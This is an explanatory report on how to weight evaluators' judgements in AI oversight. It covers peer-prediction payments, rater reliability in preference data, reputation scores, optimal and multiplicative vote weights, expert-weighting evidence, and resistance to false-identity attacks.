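Peer prediction also works without known answers, but it is meant to reward honest reporting. The organiser compares each report with another person's report on the same thing and pays more when the two agree on an unexpected verdict.

*Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments* (Jurca and Faltings) uses the example of a plumber who satisfies 75% of clients on average. A satisfied client has some evidence that the plumber is good, so they put the probability that the next client will be satisfied at 87%. A dissatisfied client puts it at 39%. The website pays for a report only if it matches another client's report. It pays $1.54 for a positive match and $2.62 for a negative one.

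If the other client is honest, a satisfied client can expect 0.87 × $1.54, or $1.34, for telling the truth and 0.13 × $2.62, or $0.34, for lying. A dissatisfied client can expect $1.60 for the truth and $0.60 for a lie. In both cases the client can expect more money for telling the truth, even though the plumber's actual quality is never verified.

But if all clients always report a bad experience, their reports match every time and they earn $2.62 each, while honest clients average about $1.40. Even always reporting a good experience pays better than honesty, at $1.54. Jurca and Faltings had shown earlier that every payment scheme of this kind for yes-or-no reports has a dishonest arrangement that pays better. Five members of a panel paid this way could agree to vote "violation" every time without reading any answers.

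Comparing each report with several others can deter collusion in some circumstances. If everyone colludes and must follow the same plan, the organiser can set payments that make honesty the only stable plan, but no payment scheme can do this if colluders can give each member a different plan. If only a few evaluators collude and the rest are honest, payments can make honesty each colluder's best choice whatever the other colluders do. Payments can also make honesty the most profitable policy for one person with several false accounts. This again requires everyone else to report honestly, which an organiser worried about false accounts may have little reason to assume.

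The payments also depend on knowing in advance how often each verdict should occur, and this may be unknown for a new kind of AI model.

### Reliability in preference data

Many developers train language models on people's choices between two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that the standard model assumes all raters share the same preferences. Several studies relax this by giving each rater a reliability number, β. If the two answers have quality scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, a common form of the model says that the rater chooses the first with probability

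1 / (1 + e^(−β(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

When one answer is one point better than the other, a rater with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. A rater with β = 0 picks at random. Training can rely more on raters with a high β.

Raters differ in their values as well as their care, so someone who reads closely but prefers short answers will get a low β if most raters like long ones. One way to separate the two is to compare each rater's choices with one another. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a rater's inconsistency as a sign that the recorded choices may not be real preferences, and examines how inconsistency varies between subjects. But consistency isn't proof of quality, since a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent.

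Reliability may also change during a session. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in raters' condition as they work systematically distort their choices, and that the trained model retains the distortion. A single β would hide such an effect. Spreading gold items evenly through a session would let the organiser compare a rater's first hour with the fourth, if each hour had enough items.

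### How good scores mislead

Scoring evaluators by how often they agree with the majority requires no known answers, but it encourages conformity. If Ana recognises a rare drug interaction that she expects the others to miss, she can protect her score by voting against what she knows. X's filter for people who rate Community Notes has a related weakness, because it compares their ratings with each note's final status. The remedy is to score evaluators on gold items and later outcomes and to hide other people's votes until everyone has voted. This takes longer and leaves many judgements unscored.

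Evaluators who choose their own cases can raise their scores by choosing easy ones. Suppose Ben gets 95% right on cases where the average evaluator gets 98%, while Ana gets 75% right on cases where the average is 60%. Ana is the better judge despite her lower score. Assigning cases at random prevents this problem but stops specialists from choosing the work they know best. The organiser can instead estimate each case's difficulty together with each evaluator's ability. Ahn describes one such model, GLAD, and notes that it needs enough cases judged by several evaluators, so the organiser has to pay for repeated judgements.

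Skill in one subject may not carry over to another. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that has fixed 500 software bugs with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. A second agent has fixed only 50 bugs, with 88% success, but has also completed 30 security audits, with 85% success as judged by human experts. If a client needs an audit of software that controls $10 million, a single overall score would probably favour the first agent, which has the longer record and the higher success rate.

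In their AgentReputation design, Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. The card records how strictly each result was checked, and gives more weight to recent results and strict checks. An agent that passed ten security audits checked only by an automated scanner could therefore rank below one that passed fewer audits with stricter checks. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests signed credentials for specific abilities. Nobody has tested AgentReputation, and it has no method for measuring how strict a check is. Keeping separate records also leaves less evidence in each one. If an evaluator is right 90 times out of 100, spread evenly over ten subjects, it has ten records of 9 out of 10, each with a one-in-three chance that its true accuracy on that subject is below 80%.

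An evaluator can also build a good record with little effort and then use it to get one important lie believed. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making some honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. In the beta formula, an evaluator with 200 correct judgements on trivial cases scores 0.995, and one disastrous false judgement lowers the score only to 0.990.

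Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback on valuable transactions. If the disastrous judgement counted as 100 ordinary ones, the score would fall to 0.67. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a study of public ratings of AI agents, likewise recommends making influence cost more as the stakes rise. But important cases are rare, so scores that depend on them are less certain. The penalty also comes only after the damage. For decisions such as releasing a model, the organiser should therefore pay for a second check, however good the evaluator's record is.

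Old records can mislead because people change. ElSalamouny (2009) explains that the beta model assumes a fixed probability of success. Jøsang and Ismail deal with this by multiplying the old totals by a "forgetting factor", λ, each time a new result arrives. Suppose an evaluator gets 200 judgements right, stops paying attention and gets the next 20 wrong. Without forgetting, the score is still 0.91. With λ = 0.95, it is 0.37. However, the record then never counts for more than 1/(1 − λ) judgements, here 20, so an evaluator who has been reliable for years cannot earn the confidence that a long record would justify.

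### Newcomers and fresh starts

None of these scores deters an evaluator who can abandon a bad record by opening a new account, a practice called whitewashing. The beta formula starts newcomers at 0.5, so anyone who has been wrong more often than right gains by whitewashing. If an organiser started newcomers at 0.8, everyone below 0.8 would gain.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed the harm to a community when its members can freely change their names. In their model, people meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators earn one point each, and two cheats earn nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat earns two points and the cooperator loses one. After each round, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name.

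If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and almost everybody behaves. If name changes are free, a player can cheat and return as a newcomer. If the community responded to any cheating by ending all cooperation, one malicious player or one mistake would end it for everyone. Newcomers can instead "pay their dues" by cooperating even though veterans sometimes cheat them. After that, their names are worth keeping.

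Friedman and Resnick studied large populations where people can change their names and occasionally make mistakes. They proved that the average payoff per round in any stable arrangement is at most about 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the fraction of players who leave each round. With fixed names, the average is about 1. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the community therefore loses about 5% of the payoff it could have had with fixed names. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss, because nobody can distinguish them from cheats who have changed their names.

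An entry fee can replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may exclude poor people who would have behaved well. Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonym, which follows the same principle as the site-specific pseudonyms of personhood credentials. It restores nearly full cooperation in the model because people can no longer escape a bad reputation by changing names.

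The model treats reputation as a way to motivate people and leaves out differences in skill. Evaluators differ in skill, so an organiser has reason to be careful with newcomers even when nobody can change names. Chishti and colleagues suggest larger deposits, low-risk tasks or demonstration tasks for new AI agents, and say the right balance is still unknown. For human raters, gold items can shorten the time needed to build a track record. A newcomer who gets 28 out of 30 right in the first session has a score of 29/32, or 0.91, before any of their votes count.

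## Turning track records into weights

Once the organiser has estimated how often each evaluator is right, they must decide how much each vote should count. For yes-or-no questions, the best weights can be calculated exactly if the evaluators make their mistakes independently and the organiser knows their true accuracies. In practice neither condition holds fully, so counting all votes equally is sometimes safer.

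### The best weights for a yes-or-no question

Suppose the panel of five is judging whether an answer breaks the rule about drug doses. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80%, and Chloe, Dan and Emma 60% each. Assume there is a 50% chance of a violation before anyone votes, and that each member is equally accurate on violations and harmless answers.

Ana votes "violation" on 90% of violations and 10% of harmless answers. Her vote for "violation" therefore multiplies the odds of a violation by 0.9/0.1, or 9. A vote from an evaluator with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 4 for Ben and 1.5 for each of the others. A vote for "no violation" divides the odds by the same number. If Ana and Chloe vote "violation" and the other three disagree, the odds are

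(9 × 1.5) / (4 × 1.5 × 1.5) = 1.5,

which means a 60% chance of a violation. An organiser who always picks the likelier verdict will be right as often as the votes allow.

Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Each evaluator gets the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

and the side with the larger total wins. Ana's weight is 2.20, Ben's is 1.39 and the others have 0.41 each. Nitzan and Paroush proved in 1982 that this rule is optimal for independent evaluators with known accuracies, as *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) recounts. An evaluator who guesses gets a weight of zero. One who is right only 40% of the time gets −0.41, so their vote counts for the other side.

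If violations are rare, the organiser also has to add the starting odds. When one answer in ten breaks the rule, the score for "violation" starts at ln(1/9), or −2.20, which exactly cancels a "violation" vote from Ana.

A simpler scheme would weight each member by accuracy, but on this panel it would change nothing. Ana and Ben would have a combined weight of 1.7 and the three weaker members 1.8, so any three members would still outvote any two.

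### What the weights gain on the panel

With equal votes, the panel is right when at least three members are right. This can happen in three ways:

- Ana and Ben are both right (probability 0.72) and so is at least one of the other three (0.936), which contributes 0.674.
- Exactly one of Ana and Ben is right (0.26) and so are at least two of the others (0.648), which contributes 0.168.
- Ana and Ben are both wrong (0.02) and the other three are all right (0.216), which contributes 0.004.

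The total is 84.7%. Ana alone would be right 90% of the time, so a plain vote wastes some of what she knows.

With the logarithmic weights, the panel follows Ana unless all four colleagues disagree with her, because only their combined weight of 2.60 exceeds her 2.20. They wrongly overrule her with probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4³, or 0.0115, and rightly overrule her with probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6³, or 0.0173. The panel's accuracy is therefore 0.9 − 0.0115 + 0.0173, or 90.6%.

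Over 1,000 answers, the others would overrule Ana about 29 times and be right in 17 of them. The organiser would be paying four extra people to get about six more answers right. Nearly all of the improvement over a plain vote comes from giving Ana's answers more weight. A panel gains more when several members are good. If Ben were also right 90% of the time, the weighted panel would be right 92.7% of the time. Even on the original panel, Ana's colleagues help the organiser notice if her work gets worse, which may be worth more than the six extra correct answers.

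### Updating the weights after each outcome

The logarithmic weights require an estimate of each evaluator's accuracy. Another method, multiplicative weights, starts without that estimate and updates the weights as outcomes arrive. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) traces it to work by Vovk in 1990 and by Littlestone and Warmuth in 1994. In the version that *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019) sets out, every evaluator starts with a weight of 1. After each outcome, the organiser multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where the loss is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. The step size, η, controls how fast the weights change.

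Suppose η is 0.5, and Ben and Chloe are wrong about the first answer. Their weights fall to e^(−0.5), or 0.607, while the other three stay at 1. The total is now 4.21, so Ben and Chloe each have 14.4% of the influence and the others have 23.7% each.

The method comes with a guarantee about its regret, which is the number of extra errors it makes compared with the best single evaluator. According to *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families* (2016), a well-chosen step size keeps the expected regret after *T* outcomes with *N* evaluators to

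√(*T* ln *N* / 2),

and no method can improve on this in the worst case when *T* and *N* are both very large. For five evaluators and 1,000 outcomes, the regret is at most about 28 errors, or 2.8 percentage points. For 50 outcomes it is about six errors, or nearly 13 points, so the guarantee means little until the record is long.

The guarantee doesn't require independent evaluators or stable accuracies, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) shows that a version with an adaptive step size also performs optimally when the outcomes are mostly random but an adversary has corrupted some of them. However, the guarantee applies to an organiser who picks one evaluator at random, with probability equal to that evaluator's share of the weight, and follows their verdict. A weighted vote can do worse, making up to about twice as many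 errors as the best evaluator, because an adversary can predict its result.

Multiplicative weights also have a lower target accuracy than logarithmic ones. After 100 answers, Ana will typically have made 10 errors and Ben 20. With η at 0.5, her weight is then about 148 (e⁵) times his, and the ratio keeps growing. The method eventually follows Ana alone, so it approaches her 90% accuracy but not the 90.6% that the panel could reach. It suits an organiser who has a steady supply of outcomes but no reason to believe the evaluators' mistakes are independent.

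Evaluators who care about their weight may also vote strategically. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) studies experts who report whatever will most improve their future standing in the pool. This can happen even with yes-or-no votes. Suppose all five panel members have equal weights, η is 0.5, and Emma knows that the others will vote "violation". She thinks a violation is 55% likely. If she agrees with them, her share stays at 20% whatever happens. If she votes against them and her own belief, she can expect 20.4% on average, because her share would rise to 29% if she alone were right. Hiding votes until the end makes this strategy harder.

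### When weights beat a plain average

A simple average often works well because individual errors partly cancel. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) define a crowd as wise if its combined estimate is expected to beat that of a member chosen at random. They show that a simple average can fail this standard when the crowd is not a random sample, but that some combination chosen in advance always meets it. Their result does not give an organiser a way to find that combination.

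The largest body of evidence concerns Cooke's classical model, which scores experts on calibration questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. In 32 of them, performance-weighted combinations beat equally weighted ones on the questions used to set the weights. This is weak evidence, since any method looks good on the data that produced it. A fair, out-of-sample test uses questions that did not help set the weights. A study's real questions seldom get answers, so researchers hold back some of the calibration questions for this test.

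Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested performance weights out of sample. He removed one calibration question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. They beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased against weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side. Both experts deserve the same weight, and together they correctly forecast 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good as the second, so the combination gives tails only a 32% chance and is then tested on that same tail. The bias is real, though two experts with exactly opposite errors are an extreme case.

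Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables on the performance of Cooke's classical model*, tried every possible division of the calibration questions into a set for calculating weights and a set for testing them. Weighted combinations beat equal weighting in 45 of 62 studies. Colson and Cooke used the same code on their 33 newer studies and favoured calculating the weights from 80% of the questions. With that split, weighted combinations did better in 26 of the 33 studies, a result with a probability of about 0.001 if weighting made no difference. The weighted combination's overall score was 3.36 times the equal-weight score on the original questions, but only 1.44 times on the held-back ones.

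Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies, and weighted combinations beat equal weights in 42. Their out-of-sample calibration score, which the paper calls statistical accuracy, was slightly worse, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They did better overall because their ranges were much narrower. Narrower ranges are valuable to someone planning for a flood, but the result is weaker evidence that weighting would help an organiser get more yes-or-no verdicts right.

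Some of the apparent benefit of weighting experts comes from asking them for ranges instead of single numbers. In one of these studies, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle value of their combined ranges was close to 200, with or without weights. Across 570 predictions, averaging middle estimates typically gave an error 1.46 times as large as combining ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights. The weights themselves therefore reduced the error by only about 12%. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that single-number estimates contain so many extreme errors that adding experts can make their average worse, however the organiser weights them.

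Weights can help only if evaluators differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts do by shuffling their answers within each of 49 panels 1,000 times. If the differences were due to luck, the experts' actual average statistical accuracy would exceed 95% of the shuffled results in only two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck could still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

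The benefit of weighting depends most on the quality of the best expert. Colson and Cooke found that the advantage of weighting almost disappeared when the best expert was poorly calibrated. In the San Diego study, weighting scored less than half as well as equal votes on the held-back questions. Cooke is an author of much of this research on his own method. Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe the merits of performance weights as still disputed in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*.

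### Forecasting tournaments and platforms

Forecasting competitions provide evidence from questions about current events, whose answers become known. The Good Judgment Project won a tournament run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It identified a small group of "superforecasters" among more than 3,000 participants by their results. Colson and Cooke point out that this amounts to giving 98% of the participants a weight of zero. The project also trained forecasters and organised some of them into teams, so its win does not show how much selection alone helped.

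Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, made a more direct comparison, using forecasts from 1,233 volunteers on a public website. They weighted each forecaster by contribution, the average change in the crowd's score when that person's forecasts are included. For a yes-or-no event that happens, the crowd scores 100 − 100(1 − *m*)², where *m* is its average probability. Suppose Ana says 80%, her four colleagues each say 30%, and the event happens. The average is 40% and the score is 64. Without Ana, the average would be 30% and the score 51, so she contributed 13 points. Without Ben, one of the four colleagues, the score would be about 67, so he contributed about −3.

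Only forecasters with a positive average contribution keep their weight. These weights beat a plain average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Budescu and Chen found the same pattern in professional economic forecasts for the European Central Bank. They explain that most forecasters do well on the same easy questions and badly on the same hard ones, so an ordinary track record barely separates them. A contribution score gives forecasters credit for being right when the crowd is wrong. Calculating the score still requires a track record, and the average volunteer had answered only about ten questions.

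### When the estimated accuracies are wrong

The panel's 90.6% figure is based on the organiser knowing every member's true accuracy. If the organiser instead has only five gold items per member, there is a 22% chance that at least one of the three weaker members gets all five right. If the organiser used the raw proportion, that member's estimated accuracy would be 100% and their weight would be infinite.

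The beta formula prevents infinite weights, but it can still produce bad ones. Suppose that Chloe gets five right, Ana four, and Ben, Dan and Emma three each. The formula gives Chloe an accuracy of 6/7 and a weight of 1.79. The other four weights total 1.78, so Chloe's vote decides every case and the panel is right only 60% of the time.

Shrinking the weights towards equality protects the panel from this kind of accident. The organiser converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, then averages each share with 20%, the share each evaluator would have if all were weighted equally. The table shows the panel's true accuracy under each rule.

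| Rule | Organiser knows the true accuracies | Organiser relies on the unlucky gold items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| Full logarithmic weights | 90.6% | 60.0% |
| Weights halfway to equal | 88.8% | 85.2% |

Shrinking loses less than two points when the estimates are perfect and gains 25 when they are bad. The unlucky result is a deliberately harsh example, but weights based on longer tests can also be unstable. Cooke and colleagues re-examined an ice-sheet study with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, recalculating the weights from every possible set of 13 questions. Only eight experts received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions the researchers left out.

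Longer records need less shrinkage. The organiser can choose the amount by holding back some gold items, trying several amounts and keeping the one that does best on those items. If plain votes do as well as any weights, the organiser should use plain votes, which are easier to explain to the evaluators.

### Concentration and caps

Weights can also leave a large panel dependent on one or two people. A common measure of this is the effective number of evaluators, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. Five equal evaluators have shares of 0.2, and 1/(5 × 0.2²) is 5. With the full logarithmic weights, Ana's share is 0.458, Ben's is 0.289 and the others have 0.084 each, which gives

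1 / (0.458² + 0.289² + 3 × 0.084²) = 3.2.

By this measure, the weighted panel is about as diverse as three equal evaluators. The figure understates Ana's power, since the panel's verdict matches hers 97% of the time. In the unlucky case, the effective number is 3.0 even though Chloe decides every result. The organiser should therefore also find the smallest number of people who can together decide a result, because that is how many an outsider would need to bribe.

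A cap limits any one evaluator's share of the total weight. If nobody on the panel may hold more than 30%, the organiser cuts Ana's share to that level and divides the excess among the others in proportion to their weights. This pushes Ben over the limit too, so both end at 30% and the other three have 13.3% each. Ana then wins only if Ben or two of the other three agree with her. On this panel, the cap leads to the same decisions as weights halfway to equal, so it gives 88.8% with the true accuracies and 85.2% with the unlucky gold items.

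*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) uses limits of this kind. Condorcet's theorem holds that a majority vote among many independent voters is almost certainly right if each voter is right more often than not. The paper calls the logarithmic weights mathematically optimal but potentially problematic in practice. It replaces them with weights that have a floor, a ceiling and some random error, and concludes that these can still correct for almost any pattern of incompetence among the voters.

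A cap can make the combined judgment worse when one evaluator is outstanding. In the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found that weighting scored twice as well as equal votes where it gave all the weight to the best expert, and 1.4 times as well elsewhere. The case for a cap is therefore stronger when records are short or when outsiders have a motive to influence the result. An organiser should also apply the cap to each principal rather than each account, because a firm with three auditors on a panel could otherwise hold up to three times the capped weight.

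### Questions without a right answer

All these methods assume that some verdicts are correct. That assumption fits factual questions, such as whether an answer recommends a drug dose, but it fits less well when the question is partly about values, such as whether a chatbot should ever recommend one. Some people care most about access to advice and others about the risk of harm, and no later outcome will show whose priorities were right.

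An organiser who weights such votes anyway usually has to use agreement with other raters in place of accuracy. Suppose that 70 of 100 raters want the chatbot to recommend doses and 30 do not, and that they divide the same way on every similar question. Each majority rater agrees with 70% of the other raters, and each minority rater with 29%. The logarithmic formula then gives majority raters a weight of 0.83 and minority raters a weight of −0.88. The negative weight turns the minority's votes into votes for the majority's view, so a 70 to 30 split becomes unanimous support. Setting negative weights to zero would not help much, because the minority's votes would then not count at all.

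The same thing can happen less visibly when a developer trains a model using the reliability number β, which partly reflects shared taste. The model then learns the majority's preferences more strongly than the raters expressed them, and nobody could tell from the final scores that the raters had disagreed.

For questions of value, the organiser can give each distinct person one vote and report how the votes divided. If the sample doesn't match the population, the organiser can weight the votes to correct for this. These weights depend on whom voters represent rather than how well they judge. Gold items can still show whether someone read the answers, but the organiser should use them only to decide whose votes to admit. It should also check whether the test is more likely to exclude some groups, such as people reading in a second language.

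Many evaluation tasks mix both kinds of question. To decide whether a medical answer is acceptable, evaluators must judge whether the dose is correct, whether the warning is clear and whether a chatbot should be giving the advice. The organiser can ask these questions separately, weight pharmacists by their track records on the dose question, and count everyone equally on whether a chatbot should be giving the advice.

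## Why false identities defeat many weighting rules

Before relying on a weighting rule, the organiser should check whether an outsider can gain influence by posing as several people. One way is to imagine a party with a fixed amount of money or skill using several accounts instead of one, and compare its total influence in the two cases. If the total is higher with several accounts, the rule fails this splitting test, and anyone who can easily open more accounts has a reason to do so.

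### The splitting test

The table applies the test to a party that goes from using one account to using 25. The party has 100 credits to divide under the middle three rules. Each account has a record of being right 60% of the time under the last rule.

| Rule | Influence with one account | Influence with 25 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 1 | 25 |
| In proportion to credits deposited | 100 | 100 |
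| Square root of credits | 10 | 50 |
| Square of credits | 10,000 | 400 |
| Logarithmic weight for accuracy | 0.41 | 10.14 |

Designers use square-root rules, often called quadratic voting, to restrain rich voters. Casting *v* votes costs *v*² credits, so a hundred times the money buys only ten times the votes. A voter with 100 credits can cast 10 votes from one account, but splitting the credits evenly across 25 accounts lets each cast 2 votes, for a total of 50. Splitting evenly over *k* accounts multiplies influence by √*k*, so the rule restrains the rich only if something else stops them from opening extra accounts.

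Squaring each account's credits discourages people from splitting their credits across accounts but encourages them to pool credits with others. Two allies with 100 credits each have a combined influence of 20,000 if they vote separately and 40,000 if they share an account. Only a proportional rule gives nobody a reason to split or pool credits.

The logarithmic weights from the panel of five fail the test too. Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dan and Emma have a combined weight of 4.80. An account that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so an outsider with twelve such accounts has 4.87 and can overturn a unanimous verdict. With equal votes, six accounts would have been enough. When the honest members disagree, the outsider needs far fewer accounts. If Ana votes one way and her four colleagues the other, the margin is 0.41, and two accounts can reverse the result.

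The formula fails because it assumes the accounts reached their verdicts independently. If twelve separate people, each right 60% of the time, all agreed, the odds in favour of their verdict would be about 130 to 1. If one such person controlled all twelve accounts, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1.

Splitting answers across accounts increases an outsider's total weight, even if the outsider does no extra work. Suppose the outsider gets 72 of 120 gold items right in a single account. The beta formula gives that account a weight of 0.40. If the outsider spreads the same answers over twelve accounts, with 6 right out of 10 in each, every account has a weight of 0.34 and their total weight is 4.04.

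Two of the safeguards that protect the panel from bad estimates don't help here. A cap of 30% per account doesn't affect the outsider, whose twelve accounts each hold about 4% of the total. Moving the weights halfway to equality makes the attack easier, because equal votes favour whoever has the most accounts, and eight false accounts would then be enough instead of twelve.

### The cost of influence

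An outsider who has to earn a record pays for the work as well as for the account. If each of *k* accounts costs *v* to verify and needs *j* judgements at a cost of *h* before its votes count, the cost of influence is

*k* × (*v* + *j* × *h*).

These prices are illustrative. Suppose the panel asks each newcomer for 50 judgements and checks only a phone number, which costs ten cents. A person who earns $20 an hour and spends three minutes on each judgement costs $1 per judgement, so twelve accounts cost about $601. If an AI system does the same work for one cent per judgement, the twelve accounts cost $7.20. An AI system that matched Ana's accuracy of 90% would need only three accounts, which would cost $1.80 in total.

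Cheap AI labour therefore removes most of the protection that a required track record used to give, so the cost of the identity check has to provide it instead. If the panel required a personhood credential and renting one cost $200, the three accounts would again cost about $600, nearly all of it for the credentials.

Even the estimated cost of human labour may be too high. If every newcomer judges the same 50 answers, the outsider can judge them once and copy the ratings into all twelve accounts for about $51. Giving each newcomer different items prevents this. An organiser who pays raters also refunds the outsider's costs.

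Short tests let outsiders succeed without any skill. Someone who tosses a coin gets at least 6 out of 10 gold items right 38% of the time, so an outsider who opened 32 accounts and guessed on every item could expect about twelve to score 60% or better. To get the same twelve, the outsider would need about 120 accounts with 50 items and more than 400 with 100 items. Longer tests therefore make guessing less effective, but they also delay honest newcomers.

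### Endorsements and transferred trust

Many reputation systems have no gold items and calculate scores from what accounts say about one another. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that such a system cannot resist false identities if it is symmetric. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman explains that a system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so relabelling the accounts leaves every score the same.

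Suppose the panel members endorse one another and Ana has the most endorsements. The outsider opens five accounts and has them endorse one another in the same pattern. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so the false Ana gets the real Ana's score. This argument assumes that accounts and endorsements are free to create and that the rule uses no other information. A rule that also used gold items would avoid this problem, as long as the false accounts could not copy the real Ana's answers.

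A trusted starting point also breaks the symmetry. The organiser might start with Ana, whom they know, and treat each endorsement as a pipe with limited capacity. An account's score is the most that can flow to it from Ana, which computer scientists call maximum flow. Any flow to the outsider's false accounts must pass through endorsements that honest people gave the outsider, so no false account can score more than those endorsements can carry, however many accounts the outsider opens.

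Cheng and Friedman counted this kind of rule as resistant. In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues object that this standard applies to each account separately. Under maximum flow, each of a thousand false accounts can have the outsider's full score, and an outsider who votes with all of them benefits from the sum of their scores.

Seuken and Parkes studied the same problem in file-sharing networks, where members do work for one another and serve those with the highest scores first. Members can't see transactions between others, so the scores depend on reports. In their example, a member does 10 units of work for you, creates three false accounts, and reports that each account has done 10 units of work for the member. If you trust the report, you serve all three accounts, even though they have done nothing. The member can create three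 more when the first three run out of credit.

Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, claimed that no reasonable scoring rule could prevent such attacks from being "strongly beneficial", meaning the attacker's return on the work invested has no upper limit. They assumed that inactive accounts don't affect anyone's score, that names don't matter, that nobody gains by misreporting their own transactions, and that one favourable report can raise a stranger's score.

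Stannat and colleagues found that the proof ignored the work the attacker had first done to earn trust. Once that work is counted, a single false account gives only a limited return, and the proof fails. They repaired the result by adding the assumption that reports about additional newcomers do not lower the scores of earlier ones. Under that assumption, the attacker does the work once and can then add profitable accounts forever. Seuken and Parkes told them they agreed with the correction.

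In *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), Seuken and Parkes had themselves counted the initial work against an attacker's gains. They showed that an attacker can gain without limit under a rule that lets one trusted member pass trust on to any number of newcomers. A safer rule exists if a member only needs to be able to pass trust to one newcomer. It keeps a balance of trust for each member and reduces it whenever someone receives work on that member's recommendation. An attacker can still get some undeserved work, but only until the balance runs out.

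Seuken and Parkes describe a stricter rule that removes the remaining gain from false accounts by lowering a member's own score whenever a newcomer they recommended receives work. But under this rule, honest members do better by keeping quiet about good newcomers. An evaluation panel that made members answer for the people they vouch for could have the same problem, and would need to reward good recommendations as well as punish bad ones.

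Stannat and colleagues set out conditions under which an attacker's total score stays within a fixed multiple of the score earned through honest work. The most important is that all the newcomers one member vouches for share roughly the score that a single newcomer would have had. If one newcomer vouched for by Ana would get a weight of 0.41, ten would get about 0.04 each, whether they are false accounts or excellent toxicologists from her department. Stannat and colleagues acknowledge that such rules give some honest members less than they deserve.

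Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can at once handle every type of contribution, do without trusted parties and fully resist false identities. The conjecture is unproven, but it fits the results above. AI oversight can usually rely on a trusted party, since a regulator or an organiser can check identities. In experiments on more than 150 weeks of records from MakerDAO, an online organisation, they also found that letting old feedback fade made attacks with false accounts more effective. An organiser who uses a forgetting factor to keep scores up to date should therefore test how it affects such attacks.

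### Voting rules that extra accounts never help

Instead of using scores, an organiser could look for a voting rule that makes a second account useless. Vincent Conitzer studied such rules in 2008 and called them anonymity-proof. They can decide very little on a yes-or-no question, as a short argument shows.

Let *f*(*a*, *b*) be the probability that the panel declares a violation when *a* accounts vote "violation" and *b* vote "no violation". The rule may use chance, but it treats all accounts alike and favours neither verdict. Two further requirements almost settle it:

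- Voting must never hurt the voter's own side, so one more "violation" vote cannot lower *f*.
- A second account must never help its owner, so once someone has voted "violation", another "violation" vote cannot raise *f*.

Together these mean that additional "violation" votes after the first don't change *f*, and neither do additional votes after the first on the other side. Every split vote therefore has the same result as a one-to-one tie, and a rule that favours neither verdict has to decide it by a fair coin toss.

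Such a rule can follow the voters only when they are unanimous. If all five panel members vote "violation" and the outsider votes against them, a coin toss decides the verdict. The outsider needs only one account to force this, and the other five add nothing. On a ranking site, a coin toss would also decide a vote of 1,999 to 1.

The rule can do more if accounts cost money. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, mention a proposal by Wagman and Conitzer that limits how far each voter can shift the probabilities. For example, if an extra account costs $10 and an attacker would pay $1,000 to change the result, a vote that moves the probability by less than one percentage point isn't worth buying. The organiser has to know roughly what the result is worth to the attacker, and with a small panel the result would still depend heavily on chance.

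### The influence limiter

These voting rules ignore whether a voter turns out to be right. When the organiser eventually learns the answers, it can do much better. Even ordinary multiplicative weights then offer some protection, since their regret bound over 1,000 outcomes rises only from about 28 errors with five accounts to about 83 with a million. But those errors may come at the start, when the false accounts have nearly all the weight.

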